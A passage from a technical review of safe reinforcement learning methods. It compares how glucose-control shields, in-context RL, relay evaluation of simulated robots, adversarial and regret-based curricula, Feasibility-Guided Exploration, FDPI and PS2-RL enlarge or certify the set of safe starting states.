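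Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the shield when it permits only actions whose predicted glucose stays above 70 + ε mg/dL. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction never exceeds the true glucose level by more than ε, then the true level stays above 70 with at least that probability. The threshold of 80 mg/dL corresponds to ε = 10. On held-out days of simulated data, the network's average error was 2.8 mg/dL, well within that margin. But in a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with Type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with Type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. Fitting the network's weights to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

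The prediction network is therefore also less accurate for unfamiliar patients, so the theorem's condition looks doubtful where the shield is most needed. The implementation also departs from the theorem, because the shield makes flagged actions unlikely but doesn't forbid them. It also suspends its predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made it overreact. The evidence for the shield is the substantial measured improvement rather than the theorem's guarantee.

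### Obstacles moved from the centre to the edge

A policy can also keep learning about an unfamiliar environment after training ends. With *in-context reinforcement learning*, the network's weights stay fixed, but its input includes a record of earlier episodes in the same environment, so its behaviour can improve as the record grows. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether such policies also learn to be safe in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

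In the simplest task, an agent starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid that contains a goal and 25 obstacles. It observes its own position but not the goal or the obstacles. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step onto an obstacle incurs a penalty of 1. A continuous version of the task uses two simulated robots, Point and Car.

Moeini and colleagues argue that many tests of generalisation are too easy. If training places goals only on the black squares of a chessboard, a goal on a white square is new, but the policy can reach it by interpolating between goals it knows. They therefore changed the whole distribution of layouts between training and testing. In training, the probability of a goal or obstacle at distance d from the centre is proportional to e^(−αd), with α = 0.5, so goals and obstacles cluster in the middle. In testing, it is proportional to e^(αd),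 so they cluster at the edge.

By this formula, the goal lies on the outermost ring of cells in about 18% of training layouts and 62% of test layouts. Individual edge positions are therefore familiar from training, but layouts with nearly everything at the edge are extremely rare, though still within the training distribution. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions separate completely, but only as α grows without limit. Their proof also uses the square of the distance. If the experiments did too, training would have included almost no edge goals, and the test would be much harder.

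Their own method, SCARED, penalises only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds a budget. On the edge layouts, its return rose and its cost fell as the record of episodes grew. The alternatives did worse:

- Safe algorithm distillation imitates logs of other algorithms as they learn. It adapted more slowly than SCARED on the grid. On Point and Car its return rose, but its cost did not fall.
- SafeMeta and a penalised version of MAML update the network's weights during the test. Neither reliably learned to be both safe and successful, although both had an advantage that SCARED lacked.

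Moeini and colleagues also varied the budget. SCARED's most expensive episode tracked the budget closely, and nearly all its episodes stayed within it.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a filter to SCARED. Four networks each predict the cost of the rest of the episode after each candidate action. The filter makes an action less likely if the highest of its four predictions exceeds the remaining budget, with a tolerance of 25% or 50% depending on the task. On the grid, the average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87 per episode and the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90. When they trained the same networks without the filter, the return was still 0.81, but the cost was 2.00. Most of the improvement in return therefore came from the extra training, while the cost fell only with the filter.

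The filter also reduced average costs from 4.0 to 3.0 on Point and from 2.95 to 2.4 on Car, but these averages exclude the start of each test. The filtered policy had higher costs than plain SCARED in the first two episodes on Point and in the first on Car. The layout is least familiar in those episodes, and a real machine may not get a third episode. Because a policy can discover a hidden obstacle only by running into it, no policy is guaranteed to avoid collisions in the first episode. These tasks are therefore a poor model of situations where collisions must never happen.

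The results are averages, so they don't show how many episodes went over budget. The budgets were also generous, at 1 to 15 on the grid and 10 to 50 on the two robots. When the budgets were close to zero, the filtered policy's average exceeded them. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues also don't give scores for centre layouts, so their experiment ranks methods on unfamiliar layouts but doesn't measure how much performance each method lost when the layouts changed.

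The good early results on Point and Car didn't last. In training, the policy received a record of about 20 episodes. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues ran the filtered policies for 100 episodes, always supplying a record of that same length. On Point, the cost per episode rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100, while the return halved. On Car, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.05. The layout had not changed, and by then the policy had explored it at length. The most likely explanation is that the record had become unfamiliar, since training never included one from so late in a run.

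Interpolation isn't always safe either. In another task, the simulated robot HalfCheetah had to run at new target speeds within the training range. The filter cut its cost by 81%, but also cut its return by 39%. In about a fifth of decisions where some budget remained, none of the sampled actions passed the filter. The networks predicted the robot's next state less accurately on this task than on any other, so the filter was probably rejecting many safe actions.

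### Taking over midway through another policy's run

An older design, *relay evaluation*, gives much stronger evidence that success is possible from each new start. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started policies from states midway through successful runs by other policies, which they call strangers. At least one policy was therefore able to succeed from each of these states, because the stranger completed its run from there.

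The experiment used four simulated robots: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, Lan and colleagues trained ten policies with each of four algorithms, or 160 policies in total. The algorithms were SAC, TD3 and PPO, which are in common use, and a version of PPO designed to withstand small errors in the observations. Each policy ran 200 episodes as usual. Lan and colleagues kept the 100 episodes with the highest return and sampled five states from each, early enough to leave time for a proper test. Every other policy for that robot then took over from these 500 states. A takeover failed if the simulator ended the episode early, typically because the robot had fallen.

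The table gives failure rates when both policies came from the same algorithm and differed only in their training run. The reference rates in brackets show how often strangers failed when restarted from their own states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) |
| Hopper | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) |
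| Ant | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) |

The low reference rates rule out the explanation that the robots were already falling. A Humanoid policy trained with PPO failed from four-fifths of the states that another PPO policy nearly always handled. Some pairings of different algorithms had even higher failure rates, with TD3 policies failing from 96% of the Humanoid states that came from the robust version of PPO. The robust version also failed often, at rates of 63% to 77% on Humanoid and 75% to 89% on Walker2d. Its training covers small changes to what the policy observes, whereas a takeover puts the whole body in a different position.

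Failure rates varied widely around the averages. For SAC on Humanoid, the mean failure rate was 38% with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some policies rarely failed when taking over from certain other policies. Policies on Ant generalised well, with failure rates between about 2% and 10% for every pairing of algorithms.

Lan and colleagues watched the SAC policies run the Humanoid and found that each one kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed even among policies trained with the same algorithm. A policy that takes over from another therefore has to move the body into its own posture without losing balance, which it has rarely or never practised. A clumsy transition matters less on Ant because four legs keep the body up.

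Lan and colleagues suggest that the policies memorise actions for a limited number of states and may not have learned to balance in general. The evidence is equally consistent with each policy having learned to balance, but only around its own posture. Under either explanation, a policy's safe set covers the states near its usual path but excludes many other feasible states.

### Whether the policy's value estimate gives warning

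SAC trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate the return that will follow an action. If that estimate dropped before a failed takeover, the machine could refuse control or ask for help. Lan and colleagues compared the estimates at states from which SAC policies later failed with the estimates at states from which they succeeded. The table shows the averages for strangers also trained with SAC, with standard deviations for the first two columns.

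| Robot | Before failure | Before success | On the policy's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 103 ± 136 | 305 ± 182 | 590 |
| Walker2d | 298 ± 135 | 394 ± 112 | 522 |
| Hopper | 337 ± 47 | 355 ± 29 | 363 |

The estimate was lower before failures on all three robots, but the ranges overlap heavily. If the spreads describe individual states and are roughly normal, a random failure state would have a lower estimate than a random success state about 81% of the time on Humanoid, 71% on Walker2d and 63% on Hopper, compared with 50% by chance.

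On Humanoid, the estimate before a successful takeover was only about half its usual level (last column), although the policy went on to earn nearly as much as the stranger would have. The estimate seems to respond to unfamiliarity as much as to danger. An alarm based on it would often sound in states the policy can handle, and on Hopper it would also miss many states where the policy fails.

### Practising from old states

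One remedy is to train the policy from states that other policies reach. Lan and colleagues first trained up to 16 extra SAC policies per robot, then started about 90% of a new policy's training episodes from states in the extra policies' runs. With one extra policy, the Humanoid failure rate on states from unfamiliar SAC policies rose from 38% to 56%, perhaps because the new policy adapted too closely to that one extra policy. With eight, the rate fell to 11%, and using 16 brought no further improvement. With 16 extra policies, producing one new policy takes 17 full training runs.

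Their second method, *Self-Trajectory Augmentation*, uses the policy's own past instead. A policy's way of moving changes during training, so its early states resemble those of a stranger. The method works as follows:

1. During training, it saves states from which the policy collected a high total reward over the next 50 steps. A high total suggests that the robot was not already falling.
2. At the start of an episode, it either uses the ordinary starting distribution or goes back to the saved states, with a fixed probability of each.
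3. If it goes back, it draws several saved states at random and starts from the one with the lowest value estimate under the current policy. The episode is short, because failures tend to occur soon after a takeover.

The estimate works well for choosing practice states in the third step, though it would make a poor alarm. This is because mistakenly choosing an easy state wastes only a short practice episode, while a false alarm interrupts a machine's work.

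The table shows the failure rates of SAC policies when they took over from SAC strangers.

| Robot | Ordinary training | States from 16 other policies | Own old states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

All three kinds of policy trained for three million steps, not counting the 16 extra policies. Self-Trajectory Augmentation did best on Humanoid, where 16 extra policies can't represent all the ways of running. On Hopper, which has far fewer ways to move, 16 were enough. Self-Trajectory Augmentation's results on Hopper and Walker2d also depended on tuning. With five candidate states in the third step, its failure rates were 14.1% on Hopper and 9.6% on Walker2d.

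Choosing saved states by value estimate mattered most on Humanoid. The failure rate was 5.8% when the chosen state was the one with the lowest estimate out of five, and 19.7% when a single saved state was picked at random. The hardest unfamiliar states were the Humanoid states of the robust PPO policies, from which the improved policies still failed 25% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary SAC.

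### Whether deployment visits such states

These failures arguably don't matter for a walking robot that always starts from a standing position under one controller. It will never start in the middle of another controller's stride, so the 81.6% failure rate doesn't apply to it. Designers can often avoid mid-stride starts, for example by switching controllers only when the robot is standing still.

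The objection doesn't hold for the diabetes experiment, because a medical controller needs to work for more patients than the one it trained on. It is also weak for a car that takes over from a human driver, which Lan and colleagues use to motivate their work but didn't test. The human determines the car's speed, gap and lane position at handover. A policy that keeps long gaps in its own driving will rarely have been 40 m behind another car while closing at 20 m/s, but a driver who follows closely may hand over in that state. On the slightly slippery road of the earlier braking example, full braking would still prevent a crash, but a policy that has never had to brake so hard may not do it in time.

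The rates for walking robots don't apply to cars. A car doesn't fall over when its controller responds late, and in light traffic it can usually slow down and recover, so ordinary handovers may be closer to Ant than to Humanoid. A handover just before a hazard leaves much less room for error. Relay evaluation could measure both kinds, with human drivers as the strangers. Researchers would record drives that ended safely, start the policy in simulation at moments along them, and count the crashes. The driver's safe continuation would show that each start was feasible, provided the simulator reproduced the car and the traffic accurately.

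Designers have some reason to train policies for handovers even if they expect none. In ordinary tests, policies trained with Self-Trajectory Augmentation matched or slightly exceeded the average return of standard SAC on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. They also failed less often on all three, with the largest drop on Hopper, from 5.8% of episodes to 0.4%. The standard Hopper policies evidently reached states in their own runs that they couldn't handle.

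## Training methods that enlarge the set of safe starting states

Self-Trajectory Augmentation made failed takeovers much rarer by changing only where practice episodes began. Many other methods also improve a policy by choosing its starting conditions, and they differ mainly in how they choose them. A good rule selects starts that are feasible but that the policy can't yet handle. These are difficult to identify because a crash alone doesn't show whether the start was hard or impossible.

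### Uniform sampling and fixed curricula

Domain randomisation chooses starting states without regard to whether the policy can still learn from them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as the special case of a selection rule that gives every start the same score. As training succeeds, more episodes are wasted on starts the policy has already mastered. In ToyLevels, once a policy has mastered the easy region, only one episode in 10,000 begins in a state from which it can still learn.

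A *curriculum* is a schedule that moves from easy conditions to harder ones. It can help with long action sequences, because the policy has already learned part of the task before it trains on the hard version. The evidence is mixed. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, divided a fixed amount of training data equally between difficulty levels and compared the result with training directly on the hardest level. The curriculum helped on two walking tasks and, for all but one algorithm, on a reaching task, but it brought no improvement on a navigation task.

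Designers also have to know in advance which conditions are hard, and they have to keep including easy ones in training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy can otherwise become good at the training schedule while forgetting simpler behaviour.

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) automates part of the choice of training conditions. A neural network learns from completed runs to predict future safety costs, and its predictions determine which terrain levels, commands and random events a legged robot practises with, while the reward stays the same. But predicted danger under the current policy is high for both hard and impossible conditions, so telling them apart requires some other information.

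### Training against the worst start

An alternative to averaging is to train on whatever the policy handles worst. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced one such method, RARL, which trains one policy to perform the task and another, the adversary, to make it fail by applying forces to the simulated machine. The reasoning is that a simulator's errors act like unexpected forces, so a policy that withstands the adversary should also work in the real world. In a simpler version that So and colleagues tested, the adversary acts once per episode and chooses only the starting condition.

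If the range of conditions includes impossible ones, the adversary can win by choosing those. In the braking example, it can choose a closing speed of 20 m/s on ice every time. Every policy then crashes and scores −1, so training can't improve the policy. With discounted returns, the policy can at best learn to crash later. In either case, it gets no practice on dry roads.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier adversarial methods assume someone has already tuned the range of conditions so that training for its worst case produces the right policy. To tune the range here, the designers would need to know roughly where the feasible set ends, which is part of what they are trying to learn.

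So and colleagues compared each method with domain randomisation on five tasks. They measured coverage gain, the share of feasible conditions unsolved by domain randomisation that the new method solved, and coverage loss, the share of conditions solved by domain randomisation that the new method failed. RARL had the second-highest coverage gain on three tasks, but it consistently had the highest coverage loss.

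An adversary that chose only impossible starts would not produce such gains. More likely, the adversary keeps changing which starts it chooses, so the policy practises some hard but feasible ones and forgets easy ones in the meantime. According to So and colleagues, unstable training causes the losses.

A very simple game shows how such instability can arise. The policy picks a number π, the adversary picks a number θ, and the policy's score is πθ. The solution is π = θ = 0, where neither can gain by changing its number. Suppose both players repeatedly take gradient steps of size η:

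new π = π + ηθ, new θ = θ − ηπ.

The squared distance from the solution, π² + θ², then grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps. The players spiral away from the solution, as each responds to the other's previous position.

Real control problems are mathematically less convenient than this game. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) summarises earlier findings that RARL can fail to converge even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest control problems.

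### Regret and learnability

*Regret* is the best return any policy could achieve from a start, minus the current policy's return. It is zero for starts the policy has mastered and for impossible ones. The table compares regret with two other scores, using a return of 0 for a safe episode and −1 for a failed one. In the learnability score, p is the current policy's success rate. The adversary in RARL minimizes the expected return.

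| Starting condition | Success rate p | Expected return | Exact regret | Learnability, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 50% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Feasible, never solved | 0% | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Exact regret is the only score here that distinguishes a feasible start the policy hasn't solved from an impossible one. But computing it requires knowing whether the start is feasible, so for avoidance problems it is no easier than finding the feasible set. Practical methods therefore have to estimate regret.

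So and colleagues explain how several of these estimates go wrong:

- PAIRED trains a second policy and uses its advantage over the first as the estimate. On a hard start, both policies fail at first, so the estimated regret is zero and neither gets a reason to practise there.
- FARR, the method in the 2022 paper on underspecified environments, trains a fresh policy for each start it evaluates. This is expensive, and the fresh policy may also fail if the start is too hard to learn without practice on easier ones.
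- ACCEL relies on errors in the learned estimate of the return, and often favours starts that the policy has already solved. The implementation also runs every episode to its maximum length before updating the policy, which leaves fewer updates for the same amount of simulation.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage, and reports that it improved every regret-based method tested. The weak results of PAIRED, FARR and ACCEL in the comparison by So and colleagues don't show that regret is a bad criterion, because that comparison did not include the new estimate.

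Computing learnability doesn't require knowing the best possible return. *No Regrets* (2024) defines it as p(1−p), where p is the policy's success rate from a given start, so it is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. If a single parameter w sets the success rate through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the slope of that curve is p(1−p), so learnability measures how much the success rate rises for a small increase in w. *No Regrets* cites a proof, for two simple settings, that choosing the start with the highest learnability maximises the expected improvement at each step.

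Learnability suits tasks that end in either success or failure. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a viable alternative to regret for driving, where rewards often come only when the vehicle collides or reaches its destination, and regret estimates are noisy.

This rule is good at finding the next thing to learn, but it can overlook a start that is several steps beyond what the policy can do, which is the case in the third row of the table. In the chain of ten states described earlier, a policy that acts correctly half the time succeeds in about 0.2% of episodes. If an algorithm tries that start ten times, there is a 98% chance that it sees no success and scores the start zero.

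### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

The method that So and colleagues propose, *Feasibility-Guided Exploration*, begins by changing the objective. RARL looks for the policy that does best from the worst start in the whole range Θ. The new objective is to find the largest subset of Θ from which a single policy can be safe:

maximise the size of Θ′, subject to some policy π avoiding failure from every start in Θ′.

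Impossible starts can't belong to Θ′, so they no longer interfere with the optimization. As shown earlier, a single policy that observes the whole starting condition can be safe from every feasible start, so the largest Θ′ is the feasible set.

The algorithm therefore has to learn a policy and discover the feasible set at the same time. It can do so because, with deterministic dynamics, a single safe run proves that its start is feasible. A crash doesn't prove that a start is infeasible. A start proven feasible remains so even if later versions of the policy crash from it, so the algorithm keeps a permanent list of the starts from which any version of the policy has been safe.

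Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current policy runs episodes from a mixture of starting conditions.
2. PPO updates the policy with its usual rule and a reward of −1 for failure.
3. The algorithm adds newly solved starts to the permanent list.
4. It trains two classifiers. One estimates whether a start is feasible, and the other estimates whether the current policy is safe from it.
5. From the permanent list, it selects the start that the current policy seems most likely to fail and adds it to a *rehearsal buffer*, a store of starts for further practice.

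In the experiments, 2% of the starts in the first step's mixture came from the *base* distribution that the designers specified. Another 88% were *explore* samples, which the algorithm obtains by drawing starts from the base distribution and discarding those it classifies as feasible. The remaining 10% came from the rehearsal buffer.

### How the feasibility classifier decides

If the classifier learned only from recent episodes, it would label every start that the current policy fails on as infeasible. A fraction α of its training data therefore comes from the permanent list, always labeled "feasible". The rest comes from recent episodes, labeled by whether the policy was safe.

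Consider a start on the permanent list. Let d be the density of samples near it from the list, r the density of samples near it from recent episodes, and s the current policy's success rate there. An ideal classifier would then estimate the probability of feasibility as

q = [αd + (1 − α)sr] / [αd + (1 − α)r].

This is the share of nearby training examples labeled "feasible". So and colleagues used α = 0.5 and classified a start as feasible if q was at least 0.5.

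Suppose the policy now succeeds from this start only 20% of the time. If the two densities are equal, q = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and the classifier correctly labels the start feasible. If recent episodes are three times as dense, q = (1 + 0.2 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.4, and it wrongly labels the start infeasible. The label changes when r/d reaches 5/3. If the success rate is 50% or more, the classifier always labels the start feasible. The simplified formula in the paper's main text omits part of the denominator and would give −1.4 in the second case, which can't be a probability; the appendix derivation agrees with the figures here.

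Wrongly calling a known feasible start infeasible does little damage, since the start becomes eligible for the explore samples and the policy practises it more. Wrongly calling an unsolved start feasible matters more, because exploration then skips it and only the 2% of base samples can be used to correct the mistake. An ideal classifier always gives q = 0 for an impossible start, since d and s are both zero, but a real network also generalises from neighbouring starts. It may therefore label a hard, unsolved start feasible because all the starts around it are solved.

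The classifier also cannot separate hard starts from impossible ones before the first success, because d and s are zero for both. Exploration skips starts the policy has solved, but it still spends a great deal of effort on impossible ones. In ToyLevels, once the policy has solved the easy region, hard starts would receive about 0.09% of all episodes. This is roughly nine times the 0.01% they receive under the base distribution, but the search is still inefficient.

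After the first success from a start, the algorithm adds that start to a permanent list and can choose it for rehearsal. Rehearsal uses only starts that have been safe at least once, so it never draws an impossible one. The algorithm therefore searches broadly for a first success, then deliberately practises from that start until success is reliable.

### Why old worst cases stay in the buffer

Rehearsal is the adversarial part of the algorithm, but it differs from RARL in two ways. The opponent can choose only among starts known to be feasible, and the policy trains with equal weight on all the worst cases found so far, not just the latest one. Training on all of them keeps the policy from getting worse at one start while it improves at another. A similar problem occurs in the πθ game when the two players keep reacting to each other's latest move without reaching the solution. The update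 used by Feasibility-Guided Exploration does converge to the solution in that game.

A general proof requires the score to be concave in the policy and convex in the starting condition, and the algorithm to find the exact worst start each time. Neither condition holds for a neural network controlling a robot, as So and colleagues acknowledge. Even under those assumptions, their proof applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, whereas engineers would deploy the last one. In a small test on a function that violates the assumptions, the method converged every time, but this is only weak evidence that it would converge for walking robots.

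### Results on robots, vehicles and aircraft

So and colleagues tested the method on ToyLevels and four more demanding tasks:

| Task | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|
| Dubins | Drive on a two-lane circular track without hitting two other cars |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot upright on two platforms with a gap between them |
| Cheetah | Keep a running robot's head within a height range while its platform moves up and down |
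| FixedWing | Keep one aircraft in a cone-shaped region behind another |

The eight baselines were domain randomisation, RARL, PAIRED, FARR, ACCEL, the learnability method SFL, and two curriculum methods, VDS and PLR. VDS trains three networks to predict the return and more often selects starts on which their predictions differ. PLR replays starts that score highly on an estimate of how much the policy could learn from them. All the methods used PPO with the same reward, so differences in their results should mostly reflect how they chose starts. On the four larger tasks, training lasted 50,000 updates, or about 1.5 billion simulated steps.

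According to So and colleagues, Feasibility-Guided Exploration achieved over 50% more coverage than the best existing method under challenging conditions. It had the highest coverage gain on every task and lost little of what domain randomisation already achieved. The second-best method varied from task to task.

Each method had only three training seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from chance alone. Feasibility-Guided Exploration's near-perfect coverage scores are weaker evidence, because they exclude feasible starts that no method solved, and it was usually the only method to solve the hardest starts.

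The mechanism is clearest in Hopper, where the only starting parameter is the robot's horizontal position. Staying upright over the platforms is fairly easy, and the classifier soon marked those positions as feasible. A robot that starts over the gap needs a recovery manoeuvre to avoid falling through. As the other positions dropped out of the explore samples, the gap's share of training rose to about a third, and the policy eventually solved it. VDS didn't solve it, and none of the other baselines sampled the gap as heavily. The same thing happened on the circular track with the rare combination of speeds that requires overtaking through a narrow gap.

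To test larger problems, So and colleagues used a lunar lander that has to reach a platform before it runs out of fuel. Its policy takes three successive 64-by-64-pixel colour images and a fuel reading as input. One version of the task varies only the lander's initial position, while the other varies nine parameters, including the positions of the obstacles and the width of the platform. Feasibility-Guided Exploration again had the highest safety rate in both, this time against domain randomisation, VDS and PLR. The image result is encouraging for robots with cameras, but the classifier receives the starting parameters directly instead of having to learn from images. This is possible only because the simulator provides them.

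### What each part contributes

So and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without the explore samples, which mainly add new starts to the safe set, coverage on the circular track fell sharply. Without rehearsal, which keeps old starts in the set, coverage gain fell by less, but coverage loss rose and training on ToyLevels became unstable.

They also replaced the classifier with models of the density of solved starts, which treat a start as infeasible if few solved starts lie nearby. Both density models did considerably worse than the classifier on the track, though the better one still beat PLR. The classifier was less sensitive to its settings and beat PLR at every value of α tested, though α = 0.75 would have been better for this task than the 0.5 used throughout.

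Domain randomisation worked only slightly better with an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. One would expect this if the main obstacle is too little practice from the right starting states, rather than too little variety in what the policy tries.

Since the method changes only the starting distribution, engineers can combine it with algorithms that also pursue a task reward. The simulator must be able to begin an episode from any chosen condition, and its dynamics must be deterministic. If random gusts of wind made even the best policy fail from a particular start 95% of the time, 20 attempts would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. That success would put the start on the permanent list, and rehearsal would keep selecting it as a worst case, even though further practice could achieve very little. So and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work and note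 that domain randomisation handles them more easily.

### Restoring states when outcomes are random

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces RARE, a method designed for random outcomes and for tasks in which every episode normally begins in the same small area. RARE saves states that the policy passes through and later restarts training from them. A state qualifies if the network predicts its value poorly or if similar states have rarely come up in training. RARE resembles Self-Trajectory Augmentation, but it tests the saved states before choosing among them.

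Every 10,000 episodes, RARE runs the current policy repeatedly from each saved state and measures how often the policy reaches the goal. It estimates regret by subtracting this success rate from the best rate it has previously measured at a nearby state. If it has no earlier measurement nearby, it assumes the best rate is 100%, which directs training toward new areas. One version of RARE starts episodes more often from states with high regret, and the other reuses their stored data more often when updating the network.

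The main test, Racetrack, is a grid on which a car has to reach the finish without hitting a wall. Each attempt to change speed has a 25% or 50% chance of failing, depending on the map. On one map, the car reached the finish with probability 0.74 after RARE training, 0.65 after Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.50 after ordinary Q-learning from the usual starting line.

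On another map, where outcomes are random, even the best policy often crashes from states in a narrow alley. When Gros and colleagues prioritised states by low success rate alone, the algorithm trained too much in the alley. Prioritising states by regret, the difference between a state's success rate and the best rate measured nearby, corrected this, and the average results improved.

These comparisons probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because the averages leave out training runs that never reached the goal. RARE also needs a lot of extra simulation. Measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs per state under Hoeffding's bound, a standard formula. Evaluating the 151 saved states on one map would then take more than 110,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training episodes between evaluations. Gros and colleagues may use a test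 that needs fewer runs. Even so, all methods had the same number of training episodes, and that number doesn't appear to include RARE's evaluation runs.

The regret estimate also shares a weakness with PAIRED. If every attempt near a hard state has failed, the best measured rate is zero and so is the estimated regret. RARE still gives such states a nonzero minimum priority.

Formal verification can also find useful training starts. *VESPA* (2026) uses a verifier to find regions from which the current policy violates a constraint, then draws training starts from those regions with probability p and from the usual distribution otherwise. A verifier can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach. But a counterexample shows only that the current policy fails from a state, not whether another policy could satisfy the constraint from there.

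### Collecting violations with a second policy

A safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes it harder to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Their algorithm, FDPI, learns a function F(x), the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps from state x to the first violation and γ is slightly less than 1. If the policy never causes a violation from x, F(x) = 0.

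Their random-walk example illustrates the problem. A walker begins ten steps from a violation and moves towards it with probability p at each step, or away from it otherwise. With p = 0.9, the first violation comes after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With p = 0.6, a safer policy, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation is 35. The time to failure has become four times as long but thirteen times as variable, so the same number of runs gives a worse estimate. (The paper's own formula makes the variance grow with the square of the distance, when it should grow in proportion to it, but the conclusion is the same.)

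FDPI trains a second policy to cause violations while behaving much like the main policy. Once more than 95% of sampled states appear safe, the second policy collects half of the data, without increasing the total. The algorithm then reweights the second policy's data by how likely the main policy would have been to take the same actions.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 simulated navigation and movement tasks, with five training seeds each. On most tasks, the stored data contained about ten times as many violations with the second policy as without it. FDPI had the fewest violations overall, and its return was close to the highest. On PointGoal, a navigation task, adding the second policy reduced violations from 0.61 to 0.09 steps per episode and return from 26.5 to 25.8. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 2.2 to 0.3.

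The second policy can be overused. When Yang and colleagues activated it at 50% apparent safety instead of 95%, average violations across eight tasks rose almost sevenfold, perhaps because the data no longer resembled the main policy's behaviour.

FDPI does not guarantee that the final policy is safe. Its theorems concern the error in estimating F, and its constraint applies to the average of F over starting states. An average of exactly zero would be enough to ensure safety, since F can't be negative. In practice, the algorithm treats a state as safe when its estimated F is at most 0.1. With γ = 0.97, as in the experiments, a state can pass this test even if a violation is certain to occur 76 steps later.

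FDPI also leaves the starting distribution unchanged. It makes violations more common in the data, but a start that comes up once in ten thousand episodes remains just as rare. Feasibility-Guided Exploration addresses that problem, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Certifying a set of safe starts

All the methods so far produce a policy whose safe set has to be measured afterwards. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, which instead produces a set of starting states from which safety is guaranteed. The method requires a small *base set* of states in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe forever, such as a region around steady hovering for a drone. Reinforcement learning then trains a *backup policy* to bring the system into the base set quickly without entering the failure set.

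A state belongs to the certified set if the backup policy, starting there, reaches the base set within a fixed time and stays safe on the way. Simulating the backup policy from that state is enough to check this, without verifying the neural network itself. As in Feasibility-Guided Exploration, one successful run proves the state safe, but here the guarantee has no time limit, because safety is already assured in the base set.

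A separate policy performs the task. Before each action takes effect, a final layer replaces it with the nearest one that still allows a safe return to the base set.

In the braking example, the backup policy could be full braking, and the base set could contain states with an open gap and zero closing speed. At 20 m/s on the slightly slippery road, the late-braking policy waited too long and crashed. The final layer would make it brake by the time the gap was 33 m, the distance full braking needs. If the backup policy used only half the available braking, it would need 67 m, so the start at 40 m would fall outside the certified set even though it is feasible.

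A better backup policy therefore extends the guarantee to more starting states. On a lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues increased their measure of the certified set from 0.23 with a hand-designed backup to 0.33 with a learned one. For a drone flying a loop under a ceiling, the share of relevant states from which the backup could recover rose from 60% to 84%. In a separate lane-keeping test with a longer time limit, the certified set covered 98% of the largest possible set, as computed on a grid, but they checked only one cross-section.

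In both tasks, PS2-RL was safe in all 10,000 test episodes. On the drone task, two standard algorithms that constrain expected cost were safe in 59% and 70% of episodes. Safety came entirely from the final layer. When Yun and colleagues removed it after training, the drone was not safe in any episode.

The guarantee applies only if the episode begins inside the certified set, the mathematical model is deterministic and describes the machine exactly, and the computer repeats its checks often enough that nothing goes wrong between them. Yun and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on hardware, and the largest state they tried was the drone's, which has ten dimensions. That is too many for ordinary grid methods, but fewer than in Hopper and FixedWing, on which Feasibility-Guided Exploration ran without a guarantee.

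The backup policy still learns from an average over a chosen distribution of states, so it may fail from rare ones. In PS2-RL, such a failure shrinks the certified set instead of causing an unexpected crash. Before the machine moves, an engineer can simulate the backup policy from a given starting state to check whether the guarantee covers that state.

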